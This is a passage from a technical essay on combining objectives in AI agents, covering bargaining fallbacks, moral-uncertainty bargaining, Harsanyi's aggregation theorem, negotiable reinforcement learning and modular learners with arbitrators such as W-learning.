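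With a random dictator, a lottery picks one agent, and that agent's favorite policy takes effect. If two agents have equal chances, the expected scores are halfway between the scores of their favorite policies. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses this midpoint as the disagreement point, then repeats the step on ever smaller sets of bargains until one point remains. For the fleet, three rounds reach about (0.608, 0.630), so the lottery can serve as the bargaining rule as well as the fallback.

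The random dictator point is undefined when an agent has several favorite policies. The speed agent, for example, doesn't care whether vans at full speed also waste fuel. If its chosen policy scores (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), the disagreement point falls to (0.5, 0) and the Nash solution moves to (0.768, 0.411). Spitefully choosing the more wasteful of two equally fast policies therefore works as a threat. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the problem of ties but set it aside.

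The worst-case fallback combines the lowest score that each objective could get, even if no single policy produces all of them together. It weakens any objective that has a lot to lose, and it can depend on options that nobody would choose. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a grant-maker is torn between a theory on which all sentient animals matter and one on which only humans do. The proposals have these values:

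| Proposal | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also affects animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the worst cases are 10 for the all-species theory and 0 for the other theory. With equal credences, the Nash rule funds the disease program, whose product of gains is 5 × 9 = 45. The rat experiment lowers the all-species theory's worst case to −50. Cash now has a product of 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease program has 65 × 9 = 585, so the rule funds cash instead. Because the rat experiment changes which proposal wins even though it has no chance of winning itself, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prefer to take the worst cases from the Pareto frontier only, which excludes the rat experiment.

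### The equilibrium of separate play

A designer can also let each agent act for itself and use the result as the fallback. If each of the fleet's agents controls half the vans, the speed agent drives its half as fast as possible and the energy agent drives its half as slowly as possible. The averages are (0.5, 0.5), the same as with a random dictator. If the speed agent controls three quarters of the vans, the disagreement point is (0.75, 0.25) and the compromise moves to (0.809, 0.345). An agent therefore gets a better compromise when the designer gives it more vans to control.

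Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026), in *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, set the disagreement point this way when they train a neural network. The network approximates the solution of a fluid-flow equation, and its errors in the left, center and right regions are three separate losses. It contains three smaller "expert" networks, one for each region. In the first phase, each expert adjusts only its own parameters to reduce the error in its region. The phase ends when no expert can reduce its error much by making small changes to its own parameters, and the three errors at that moment become the disagreement point. In the second phase, all the parameters are trained together to increase the product of the three improvements over that point.

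This approach is attractive because it derives the fallback from the problem, so nobody has to guess it. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as with the two soldiers who both flee, and here that is useful because it leaves room for a bargain. But the fallback depends on which expert controls which parameters and on when the first phase stops. Foglia and colleagues note that their stopping test doesn't check whether the equilibrium is stable. They also replace the product with a smoothed version that remains defined when a loss is worse than its fallback. This makes training easier, but the fallback no longer guarantees a minimum for each objective.

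### When moral theories bargain

The idea of letting moral theories negotiate comes from the parliamentary model, which Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and vote. *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online discussion that tried to make the model precise, quotes Bostrom as wanting to rule out blackmail, though he had no full specification of what that means. Blackmail is hard to specify because whether an act is a threat depends on what the delegate would otherwise be entitled to do, which is the disagreement point.

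Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the bargaining. They maximize the Nash product with each theory's gain raised to the power of its credence:

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is a theory's score for the chosen option, d is its fallback, and p is its credence. Splitting a theory into two identical copies doesn't change the outcome, because the copies divide its credence between them and their exponents add up to the original. This avoids the problem of two speed agents outweighing one energy agent. The main rival approach maximizes expected choiceworthiness, which is the sum of the theories' scores weighted by credence. Unlike the Nash product, it needs a common unit for the scores of different moral theories.

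Credences can set the fallback, the exponents, or both, and participants in the online discussion disagreed about which to use. In the fleet example, suppose speed has a credence of 75% and energy 25%. With fallbacks of zero and the credences as exponents, the compromise is (0.775, 0.4). If the fallback is instead a random dictator who favors speed 75% of the time, and the exponents are equal, the compromise is (0.809, 0.345). Using the credences in both places gives (0.837, 0.299), but this seems to count the same evidence twice.

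Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave the choice of fallback open and ask which results hold for many choices. Resistance to fanaticism, in which a theory with a tiny credence dictates the decision, is not one of those results. Suppose two theories disagree about two options, and each assigns 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other. If the fallback is worth −100 to the theory with 99% credence and 0 to its rival, the Nash rule picks the rival's option, because the likelier theory would lose so much from disagreement that it would accept either option.

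Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, object that this lets a theorist adjust the fallback until the answers look right. They propose a fallback modeled on a market, which treats each theory as an agent that owns a share of the person's money equal to the person's credence in that theory. Each agent spends its share as it sees fit, unless the agents agree on something better.

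In one example, a donor is torn equally between a theory on which it is good to create happy people and one on which it is wrong to create anyone. Without a bargain, half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception. The effects cancel out, so the outcome scores 0 on both theories. Malaria nets are worthwhile on both theories, and the Nash solution is to spend all the money on them, which scores 3 on each.

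Often no such deal exists. A donor torn between deworming pills and soup kitchens splits the money in proportion to the credences, because no trade would improve on that split by the standards of both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues welcome this result, since many philanthropists already split their money this way. But it means that the fallback alone determines the outcome. When a choice is indivisible, one version of their proposal uses a lottery weighted by credence instead. A person with 10% credence in a theory that favors pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then push him 10% of the time. One of the three authors finds that plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

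Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry more about what they call the problem of small worlds. A woman must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and separately between a charity for homeless people and one that works against human extinction. For each of her two theories, the stakes are high in one choice and low in the other. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, from worst-case fallbacks, both bargains end in a coin flip and each theory averages 0 on a scale from −10 to 10. If they bargain over both choices together, each concedes the choice where its stakes are lower, and both score 9.

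Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right scope is whatever plan the person can decide on now, which here includes both choices. For the fleet, this would mean bargaining over a whole timetable rather than one junction at a time.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining worse than at least one version of the weighted sum. In the published version of their paper (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

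### Fixing the fallback by decree

Unlike a moral philosopher, a designer of AI agents can write the disagreement point into the code and give the agents no way to change it. The agents then gain nothing by threatening sabotage, because the bargaining rule still measures gains from the same point.

A fallback can also be easier to think about than a weight, because an engineer can run the old timetable and record its scores but can't measure how much energy a unit of speed is worth. Moderate errors in the fallback also have limited effects. Near the original disagreement point, an error in the speed agent's fallback changes the final speed by only about a third of the error's size. With a weighted sum, doubling the weight on speed moved the fleet's speed from 0.5 all the way to 1.

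The decree has to name fixed numbers, however, because if it uses whatever the current policy scores, an agent that helps to run that policy can lower the other agent's fallback by wasting fuel before the talks begin. But fixed numbers go out of date. Suppose the designer sets the disagreement point at (0.6, 0.6), just inside the frontier. If heavier loads then reduce the energy saved by 0.1 at every speed, the fleet can save only 0.54 at a speed of 0.6, so no timetable gives both agents their fallback. Someone then has to choose new numbers, and each agent has an interest in what they are.

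Setting the fallbacks by decree requires the same value judgment that makes weights hard to set, because a designer can choose fallbacks that make the Nash rule select any point on the fleet's frontier. Setting the energy agent's fallback at 0.8125 and the speed agent's at zero gives (0.25, 0.9375), the same outcome as doubling the weight on energy. The weight at least makes the priority on energy explicit, whereas the fallback looks like a modest guarantee for energy even though it cuts the speed by more than half.

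A disagreement point can be easier to choose than weights when disagreement has a real consequence. If an older controller takes over whenever the agents fail to agree, an engineer can check its scores, although the designer still has to defend the advantage those scores give to one objective. If the agents never fall back on anything, choosing a disagreement point is an indirect way of choosing weights.

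## When one agent can compute the same compromise

If two agents strike a Pareto-efficient bargain and the feasible set is convex, a single agent maximizing a suitable weighted sum of their objectives could have chosen the same policy. But a designer has to find those weights, and in some situations no fixed weights work.

### Why an efficient bargain maximizes a weighted sum

For any point P on the frontier of a convex feasible set, the region of points that beat P on both objectives contains no feasible point, because otherwise P would not be efficient. That region is also convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. The line must pass through P, because P is feasible and lies on the edge of the better region.

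The line has an equation ax + by = c, with the feasible set on the side where ax + by is at most c, so no feasible point has a higher weighted sum than P when the weights are a and b. Neither weight can be negative. If a were negative, a point in the better region with a large enough x would fall on the feasible set's side of the line. With three or more objectives, a flat surface replaces the line.

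In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Andrew Critch lets the agent choose at random, at the start, which of several policies to follow from then on. The possible expected scores then form a convex set, and he uses this to prove that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the parties' expected scores.

For the Nash solution, each party's weight is 1 divided by its gain. Let the gains be g and h, and suppose a small step along a smooth frontier changes them by dg and dh. The product gh is at its maximum, so the step leaves it unchanged to a first approximation:

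h·dg + g·dh = 0

Dividing by gh gives dg/g + dh/h = 0. The sum with weights 1/g and 1/h is therefore also stationary at that point, and on a convex set a stationary point on the frontier is a maximum.

With fallbacks of zero, the fleet's gains are 0.577 and 0.667, so the weights are 1.732 for speed and 1.5 for energy. A single agent with these weights maximizes 1.732x + 1.5(1 − x²). The slope, 1.732 − 3x, is zero at x = 0.577, which gives (0.577, 0.667) again.

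The designer needs the gains to calculate the weights, but learns the gains only by solving the bargain. Guessing the weights and then correcting them can fail. Equal weights give gains of (0.5, 0.75), and dividing 1 by each gain gives new weights of 2 and 1.333. With these, the agent picks a speed of 0.75. Repeating the step takes the speed to 0.292 and then to 1, where the energy agent gains nothing and its weight becomes infinite. Smaller corrections would avoid these swings.

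The weights also go out of date when the options change. With the new vans that save 0.49 at full speed, the Nash solution is (0.908, 0.545), but an agent that kept the old weights would choose (1, 0.49). Even the updated weights, 1.101 and 1.835, don't single out the Nash solution, because the frontier is straight between (0.3, 0.91) and (1, 0.49) and every point on that stretch has the same weighted sum. Critch lists this as an open problem and suggests altering the utilities slightly so that the frontier curves.

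One agent can avoid both problems by maximizing the product of gains directly. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it can divide each party's gain by the largest gain that party could get, then maximize the smallest of these ratios. Either way, it needs only the feasible set and the disagreement point, which the bargainers would need too.

### Feasible sets with dents

Suppose the fleet has only three timetables, which score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on speed and energy. None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto frontier. With weights of w for speed and 1 − w for energy, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, the larger of them is at least 0.5, so the third timetable never has the highest weighted sum. It does have the highest product of scores, since 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the other two products are zero.

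Randomizing removes the dent in the frontier. If the fleet tosses a coin to choose between the first two timetables, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5). These beat the third timetable's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives, so the third timetable is no longer on the frontier.

Whether the coin toss is an improvement depends on whether the user judges the average scores over many runs or each run separately, a distinction drawn by Hayes and colleagues. If the user's utility is the product of the two scores, the coin toss is worth 0.25 to the first kind of user, since 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is worth nothing to the second, because every run scores zero on one objective, so the balanced timetable is better at 0.16. In Hayes and colleagues' example of a commuter, an employer who is flexible about starting times may accept some late days if early days make up for them, but one who fines every late arrival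 will not.

Randomizing is also unacceptable for some decisions. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and Hayes and colleagues warn against any policy that might open a dam's gates and drain the reservoir, even if its other outcomes are good. A designer who wants a balanced compromise may then need a non-linear rule, but one agent can apply that rule just as well as two agents can.

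### Harsanyi's case for the weighted sum

The equivalence proof shows that a weighted sum *can* reproduce an efficient bargain. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument that a group's decisions *should* maximize one. As Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, his aggregation theorem makes three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, meaning the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
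- The observer who decides for the group does the same.
- The observer respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the observer, and if at least one person prefers an option and nobody prefers the other, the observer prefers it too.

It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with positive weights, plus a constant.

The fleet shows why. Compare a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a steady timetable that scores (0.5, 0.5). Both objectives expect 0.5 either way, so by unanimity the observer must be indifferent. If W is the observer's utility, then:

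W(0.5, 0.5) = ½W(1, 0) + ½W(0, 1)

The same reasoning applies to any pair of outcomes and any probabilities, and only a weighted sum plus a constant is always consistent with it. An observer who multiplied the scores in each outcome would value the steady timetable at 0.25 and the coin toss at zero, which breaks unanimity. An observer who multiplied the *expected* scores would value both at 0.25, but would then rate the coin toss above each of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximizer cannot do.

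The best reply is that a group may have good reason to prefer the coin toss. If only one of two people can receive a benefit, the equally weighted sum is the same whether the first person gets it for certain or a coin decides. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin is better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Harsanyi answered that social decisions should meet ordinary standards of rationality, and Amartya Sen replied that this begs the question of what those standards are. Harsanyi also argued that which person one turns out to be is already a lottery, so a second lottery adds no fairness.

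Diamond's objection is strong when the objectives represent different people, but nobody is owed a fair chance when they all belong to one operator. In that case the doubtful assumption is unanimity, because an operator who needs speed and energy savings on the same day will prefer the steady timetable to the coin toss, even though each objective has the same expected score under both.

The theorem also doesn't fix the weights, so it doesn't determine which of two efficient compromises to choose. Mongin and Pivato note that each observer may arrive at different weights. Sen and John Weymark disputed how far the theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. They argued that utilities derived from choices between lotteries need not measure well-being. Greaves defends Harsanyi against them in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*.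 The dispute is about how to interpret the sum and doesn't affect the mathematics.

### Principals with different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Critch drops this assumption and considers two principals (people or organizations an agent acts for) who disagree about how the world works. An efficient policy must then evaluate each principal's prospects using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability, under that principal's beliefs, of what the agent has since observed.

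Suppose the principals start with equal weights, and the first gives heads a probability of 0.8 while the second gives it 0.2. After heads, the weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1. After tails, the ratio is 1 to 4. If each principal keeps the same probability for a second toss, another head makes the ratio 16 to 1. The principal who predicts better therefore gets more say over the agent's goals as well as its forecasts.

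Critch's example shows why both principals would agree to this in advance. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

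No fixed weights reproduce this policy. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the color. Critch shows that choosing how to break ties at the two boundaries doesn't help either. With shifting weights that start out equal, a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1 in Alice's favor. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 in the weighted sum, while splitting it scores 20.

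One agent can still compute the compromise when its two principals disagree about how the world works. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, treat which principal is right as a hidden fact. In their model, the world works as the correct principal believes, and only that principal's goals count. The agent can then use standard methods for planning under uncertainty to find an efficient policy.

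Desai and colleagues tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. The first principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that moves fail 20% of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent headed for goal 2, then turned toward goal 1 after eight moves. Each success had multiplied the first principal's relative weight by 1/0.8, for a total increase of about sixfold. In a slippery world, the first move failed. The first principal had believed this was impossible, so its weight immediately dropped to zero. Desai and colleagues warn that a principal whose weight falls may be tempted to stop cooperating.

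It is less clear that a designer should want such a policy. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet gives Alice and Bob a combined expected value of 30, while splitting gives them 40. Both can expect 27 from the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about that chance. Mongin and Pivato call similar cases "spurious unanimity", where people favor the same option for incompatible reasons. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that such bargains serve people badly when the agent knows more than its principals, and suggests trying to unify their probabilities.

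That advice seems right for objectives that have the same owner. If the fleet's speed agent and energy agent predict traffic differently, the operator wants both to use the best forecast. Driving faster just because the speed agent forecast traffic better would make little sense.

### Objectives with different discount factors

Fixed weights can also fail when everyone agrees about the facts but some objectives discount the future more heavily than others. Pitis describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

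| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice with the same weights, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

The best plan requires the agent to remember that it has already played. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action. Pitis proves that when the objectives have different discount factors, no Markovian combined reward can always satisfy expected utility, indifference between options whenever every objective is indifferent between them, and consistency over time, so that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's.

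Pitis fixes this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. After one day, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Playing again before switching to work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent works. The agent only has to remember one additional number per objective.

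Splitting the agent in two would not fix the problem. Suppose a work agent and a play agent renegotiate every morning under the Nash rule, and each scores zero if they fail to agree. The product of their scores is highest if they play for three days and then work forever, which gives 0.875 × 2.187 ≈ 1.91. The next morning they face the same bargain and again agree to three days of play, so they never work. Like the single agent, they need a record of their earlier agreement.

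A drawback of such a record is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. Pitis proposes gradually reducing the influence of past weights, so that an agent whose preferences change is not bound forever by its original plan.

### What one reward can express

Even when beliefs and discount factors agree, a single reward can express only some goals. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proves that one Markovian reward can rank all policies in the same order as a multi-objective goal only if that goal amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markovian reward therefore cannot express goals such as maximizing the lowest score, putting the objectives in strict order of priority, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, or maximizing one objective subject to a minimum on another.

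This is consistent with the equivalence proof. Weights of 1.732 and 1.5 rank the fleet's Nash solution first, but they rank other policies differently from the product. The weighted sum is 1.732 for (1, 0) and about 1.293 for (0.4, 0.4), while the products are 0 and 0.16. An agent trained on the weighted sum would therefore prefer a fleet that saves no energy to a mediocre but balanced one.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current situation is optimal under some reward. They require the full ranking of policies because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. Their result is less of a worry for an agent that can reliably find the best policy.

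Some of these goals require memory. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between one point for speed and one for energy, and aims to make the lower total as high as possible. The right choice depends on which total is currently lower, and a reward based only on the present moment can't reflect that. An agent that tracks both totals can make the right choice without a second agent.

### "Objectives are not agents"

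Hayes and colleagues make a more basic objection to the bargaining design, under the heading "Objectives are not agents". Some researchers give each objective its own agent and then choose a policy by voting or by finding a Nash equilibrium. Hayes and colleagues call this abusive because the chosen policy is not guaranteed to suit the user. Voting rules and equilibria deal with the interests of separate agents, whereas one user's objectives can differ in importance and affect each other's value. They add that a Nash equilibrium may not even be efficient.

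The objection's last point doesn't apply to the Nash bargaining solution, which is always on the Pareto frontier, but the rest does. Suppose energy savings are worth something to the fleet's operator only if speed is at least 0.7, because slower deliveries lose the contract. The Nash solution has a speed of 0.577, so it is worthless to this operator. A single agent given the operator's utility function would choose (0.7, 0.51).

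Defenders of bargaining can reply that designers often don't know the user's utility, and that a balanced compromise is then a sensible default. For that case, Hayes and colleagues instead suggest computing a set of good policies and letting the user choose. This seems better than bargaining whenever a user is available and the set is small enough to inspect.

The reply is much stronger when the objectives represent different people, because then there is no single user to ask. Hayes and colleagues partly accept this. They say that an altruistic agent can treat other agents' utilities as its objectives, and describe a fairness test called Lorenz dominance. The test sorts each outcome's scores from lowest to highest and compares the running totals. One outcome dominates another if none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher.

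For the fleet, the running totals are the lower score and the sum of both scores. The test rules out every frontier point with a speed below 0.5 or above 0.618. The remaining points run from the one with the highest equal-weight sum to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, with the Nash solution in between. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the parties could negotiate over the policies that pass. Unlike the two bargaining rules, the test requires scores on a common scale.

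### Which exceptions defeat a single agent

All the exceptions defeat fixed linear weights in some way, but none defeats every single agent:

| Situation | Problem with fixed linear weights | What one agent can do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stretch of frontier | Many policies tie | Maximize the product of gains or the smallest fraction |
| Feasible set with dents | Some efficient policies never have the highest sum | Use a non-linear rule, or randomize if the user accepts it |
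| Different beliefs | Efficient weights depend on what the agent observes | Update the weights, or agree on shared probabilities |
| Different discount factors | Today's plan is no longer best tomorrow | Remember one more number per objective |
| Thresholds, strict priorities or raising the lowest score | No weighted sum ranks all policies correctly | Use a non-linear objective, with memory where necessary |

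More generally, if the bargaining agents are programs that follow a known protocol, one agent with the same information and enough computing power can simulate all of them and carry out whatever they agree on.

The simulation needs honest inputs, and Critch warns that principals may exaggerate their fallbacks or misreport their beliefs to gain influence. But negotiators can exaggerate too, so this problem is not a reason to prefer separate agents. Separate agents can still do better if they learn their parts of the task more easily or find information that one agent would miss.

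## Single-objective learners sharing one body

A learner with only one objective can often ignore much of the world. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a simulated rabbit that has to find food and avoid a wolf on a five-by-five grid. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of the 25 squares, so a single agent has to learn what to do in 25³ = 15,625 situations. If one learner handles food and another handles the wolf, each tracks only two positions and has to learn what to do in 25² = 625 situations.

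The rabbit still has only one body, so when the learners favor different moves, an arbitrator has to pick one. The basic methods for doing this date from 1995 to 2003.

### Summed values and W-learning

Each learner scores actions by its own reward. Its Q-value Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that learner i expects if the body takes action a in situation s. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an arbitrator that adds up the learners' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total:

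choose the a that maximizes Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Some researchers use the name "greatest-mass rule" for choosing the action with the highest total value across learners. This rule can pick an action that no learner values most. Suppose the delivery fleet's speed learner values accelerating at 10, holding speed at 7 and coasting at 0, while its energy learner values them at 0, 7 and 10. The totals are 10, 14 and 10, so the van holds its speed.

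Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, took a different approach, in which the learner with the most to lose wins control. He gave this example in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (1996):

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Learner 2 | 0 | 0.9 |

Learner 1 prefers action 1 but would lose only 0.1 from action 2. Learner 2 would lose 0.9 from action 1, so it wins control and the body takes action 2. The two learners get a total of 1.9, compared with 1.1 if the arbitrator had followed the learner with the highest single value.

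In practice, a learner may not know what its rivals' actions would cost it, so W-learning estimates the losses from experience:

1. Each learner proposes its favorite action aᵢ, with a weight Wᵢ(s).
2. The body carries out the proposal with the highest weight.
3. Every other learner observes its own reward rᵢ and the new situation s′, then moves its weight toward its loss, Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)), where the maximum is over all next actions b.

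The winner's weight stays the same. The winner's loss is zero, so updating its weight would soon put another learner in the lead, and the contest would never settle.

Summing and W-learning can pick different actions when one learner faces a large loss and several others face small ones. Suppose action 1 would give one learner a loss of 5, and action 2 would give each of three others a loss of 2. Summing picks action 1, because a total loss of 5 is less than 6. W-learning picks action 2, because the learner facing a loss of 5 wins control. Humphrys did not test summing with many learners, but he expected it to work badly because the majority could outvote a learner that was about to lose its goal for good.

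Humphrys tested W-learning on a simulated house robot that had to clean up dirt, put out fires, watch strangers and recharge. A single agent scored 6.3 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with strict priorities scored 8.6. W-learning scored 13.4. The best result, 18.2, came from a variant Humphrys called "Negotiated W-learning", in which the learners look up their losses directly. At each step, one learner starts as the leader, and any learner with a larger loss can replace it, until no other learner's loss is larger. With eight learners, this took 2.3 rounds on average. Despite the variant's name, no learner makes an offer or can refuse one.

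The single agent had a harder task because it had to approximate 10.8 million values with small neural networks, while the learners in the best variant stored 1,440 values in tables. The separate learners also benefited from a search program that tried many combinations of reward sizes and kept those with the best overall scores. The winning combination gave a reward of 0.01 for reaching the charger and 1 for identifying a person. These sizes work like the weights in a weighted sum, and the search needed an overall score to find them.

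### False optimism

A summed vote can pick the wrong action even when every learner has learned its own task perfectly. Suppose the body can either collect a sure reward of 12 now, 6 for each of two learners, or drive on to a junction. Turning left at the junction gives the first learner 10, turning right gives the second learner 10, and either turn ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9.

Each learner values driving on at 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it assumes that the body will then turn its way. The values add up to 18, which is more than 12, so the body drives on. But it can make only one of the turns, so the real return is 9.

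The error comes from Q-learning, the standard method by which such learners estimate values. After each step, a learner moves its estimate Qᵢ(s, a) toward

rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b)

The maximum assumes that the learner's own favorite action will come next. At the junction, the separate maxima add up to 20, but no single action is worth more than 10 in total. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) calls this the "illusion of control".

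If the body can also wait at the junction, it waits forever and gets nothing. Each learner estimates that waiting is worth 9, for a total of 18, while either turn is worth a total of 10. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* shows that with two equal rewards, this happens whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. It cannot happen if every action is at least as good for every learner as wasting a time step, but that condition rarely holds when a body has to move around, since going toward one goal often means going away from another.

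Russell and Zimdars's remedy is for each learner to estimate what it will get under the arbitrator's actual policy. They use an algorithm called Sarsa, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action a′ that the body really takes next:

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′)

If the arbitrator always turns left at the junction, the first learner now values driving on at 9 and the second values it at 0. If the arbitrator tosses a coin, each values it at 4.5. The total is 9 in both cases, so the body correctly takes the option worth 12.

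Russell and Zimdars showed that this method reaches the best policy for the summed reward, while separate Q-learning does not. The reason is that when the arbitrator picks the action with the highest total, adding up the learners' Sarsa updates gives

(r₁ + r₂ + …) + γ max [Q₁(s′, b) + Q₂(s′, b) + …]

This is the Q-learning update for one agent whose reward is the sum of all the objectives' rewards. With the remedy, the separate learners therefore reach the same compromise as a single agent with equal weights, and can outperform that agent only by learning faster or more reliably.

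The exact equivalence also requires every learner to see the whole situation, which reduces the original saving. How soon the rabbit eats depends on whether the wolf is in the way, so a food learner that ignores the wolf can't predict this exactly. When learners see only part of the situation, *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* gives no general guarantee that their estimates will settle.

False optimism does not always ruin performance. In a simplified version of the game Ms. Pac-Man, an earlier system with separate Q-learners learned faster than several single-agent baselines and reached a better solution. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* tested this kind of system with noise added to the game and found that it became very unstable. Learners that followed the arbitrator's policy matched that system's scores and coped with the noise.

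### Reward scales and an impossibility result

The result of summing also depends on the size of each learner's rewards. In the fleet example, multiplying the speed learner's rewards by ten leaves its goal the same but changes its values for accelerating, holding speed and coasting to 100, 70 and 0. The totals become 100, 77 and 10, so the van accelerates. The speed learner now decides the vote because the energy learner's values differ by at most 10, too little to outweigh the speed learner's 30-point preference for accelerating over holding speed.

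In Simpkins and Isbell's rabbit test, the food learner got 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step, while the wolf learner got −1 when the wolf caught the rabbit and 0.1 otherwise. Multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten lowered the score the summing arbitrator eventually reached. W-learning has the same weakness, because rewards ten times larger produce losses ten times larger. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, by contrast, don't depend on the units of reward.

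To fix the problem, Simpkins and Isbell train the arbitrator too. It learns which learner's action to take in each situation, using an overall score of 1 for eating, 0.5 for avoiding the wolf without eating and 0 for being caught. With this arbitrator, multiplying the wolf learner's rewards by ten did no harm. But it can only choose between the learners' highest-valued actions, so it misses compromises like holding the van's speed. Gupta and colleagues make compromises possible by training the arbitrator to weight each learner in each situation and add up the weighted values. Both methods need someone to write an overall reward, which brings back the problem of combining the objectives in one number.

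Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that no arbitrator can have every property a designer might want. Simpkins and Isbell list the properties:

- Universality: the arbitrator can handle any set of learners.
- Unanimity: if every learner prefers the same action, the arbitrator picks it.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the comparison between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
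- Scale invariance: rescaling one learner's Q-values doesn't change the choice.
- Non-dictatorship: no learner always gets its way.

With three or more actions, no arbitrator has all five. The proof treats the learners as voters and applies Arrow's theorem on voting systems.

Summing the learners' values violates scale invariance. An arbitrator could restore it by rescaling each learner's values to the range 0 to 1 before adding them, but then a third action that one learner rates very low could change the choice between the other two by shrinking the gap between them on that learner's scale. Simpkins and Isbell's trained arbitrator violates non-dictatorship, if we count the arbitrator as a learner.

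An arbitrator can also use a disagreement point. If every action is better than disagreement for every learner, the arbitrator can multiply the learners' gains and satisfy the four conditions other than universality. Universality fails because the product no longer ranks actions sensibly when some of them are worse than disagreement. The designer also has to choose the disagreement point, which the summing arbitrator doesn't need.

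### Four bodily needs

The best-known recent evidence for separate learners comes from simulations of an animal that must balance several bodily needs. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, placed an agent on a grid with four resources concentrated in different places. Each resource raised one internal level, such as water or sugar. All four levels started at 0.5, fell by 0.004 per step and had a target of 5. The agent could see only the squares around it and its own four levels, and had 30,000 steps to learn.

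One design used a single deep neural network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of how far all four levels were from their targets. The other had a separate network for each need, and an arbitrator that added up their Q-values. Each design had about 1.09 million trainable parameters in total. Dulberg and colleagues tuned the settings for the single agent, then used the same ones for the separate learners.

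The first experiment varied how long the agents explored by moving at random. Their share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over a period of one to 10,000 steps. The single agent did better with longer periods, but the separate learners at least matched the best single agents even when the period lasted one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the learners explore for each other, because when one learner's need controls the body, the others see places they would not have visited.

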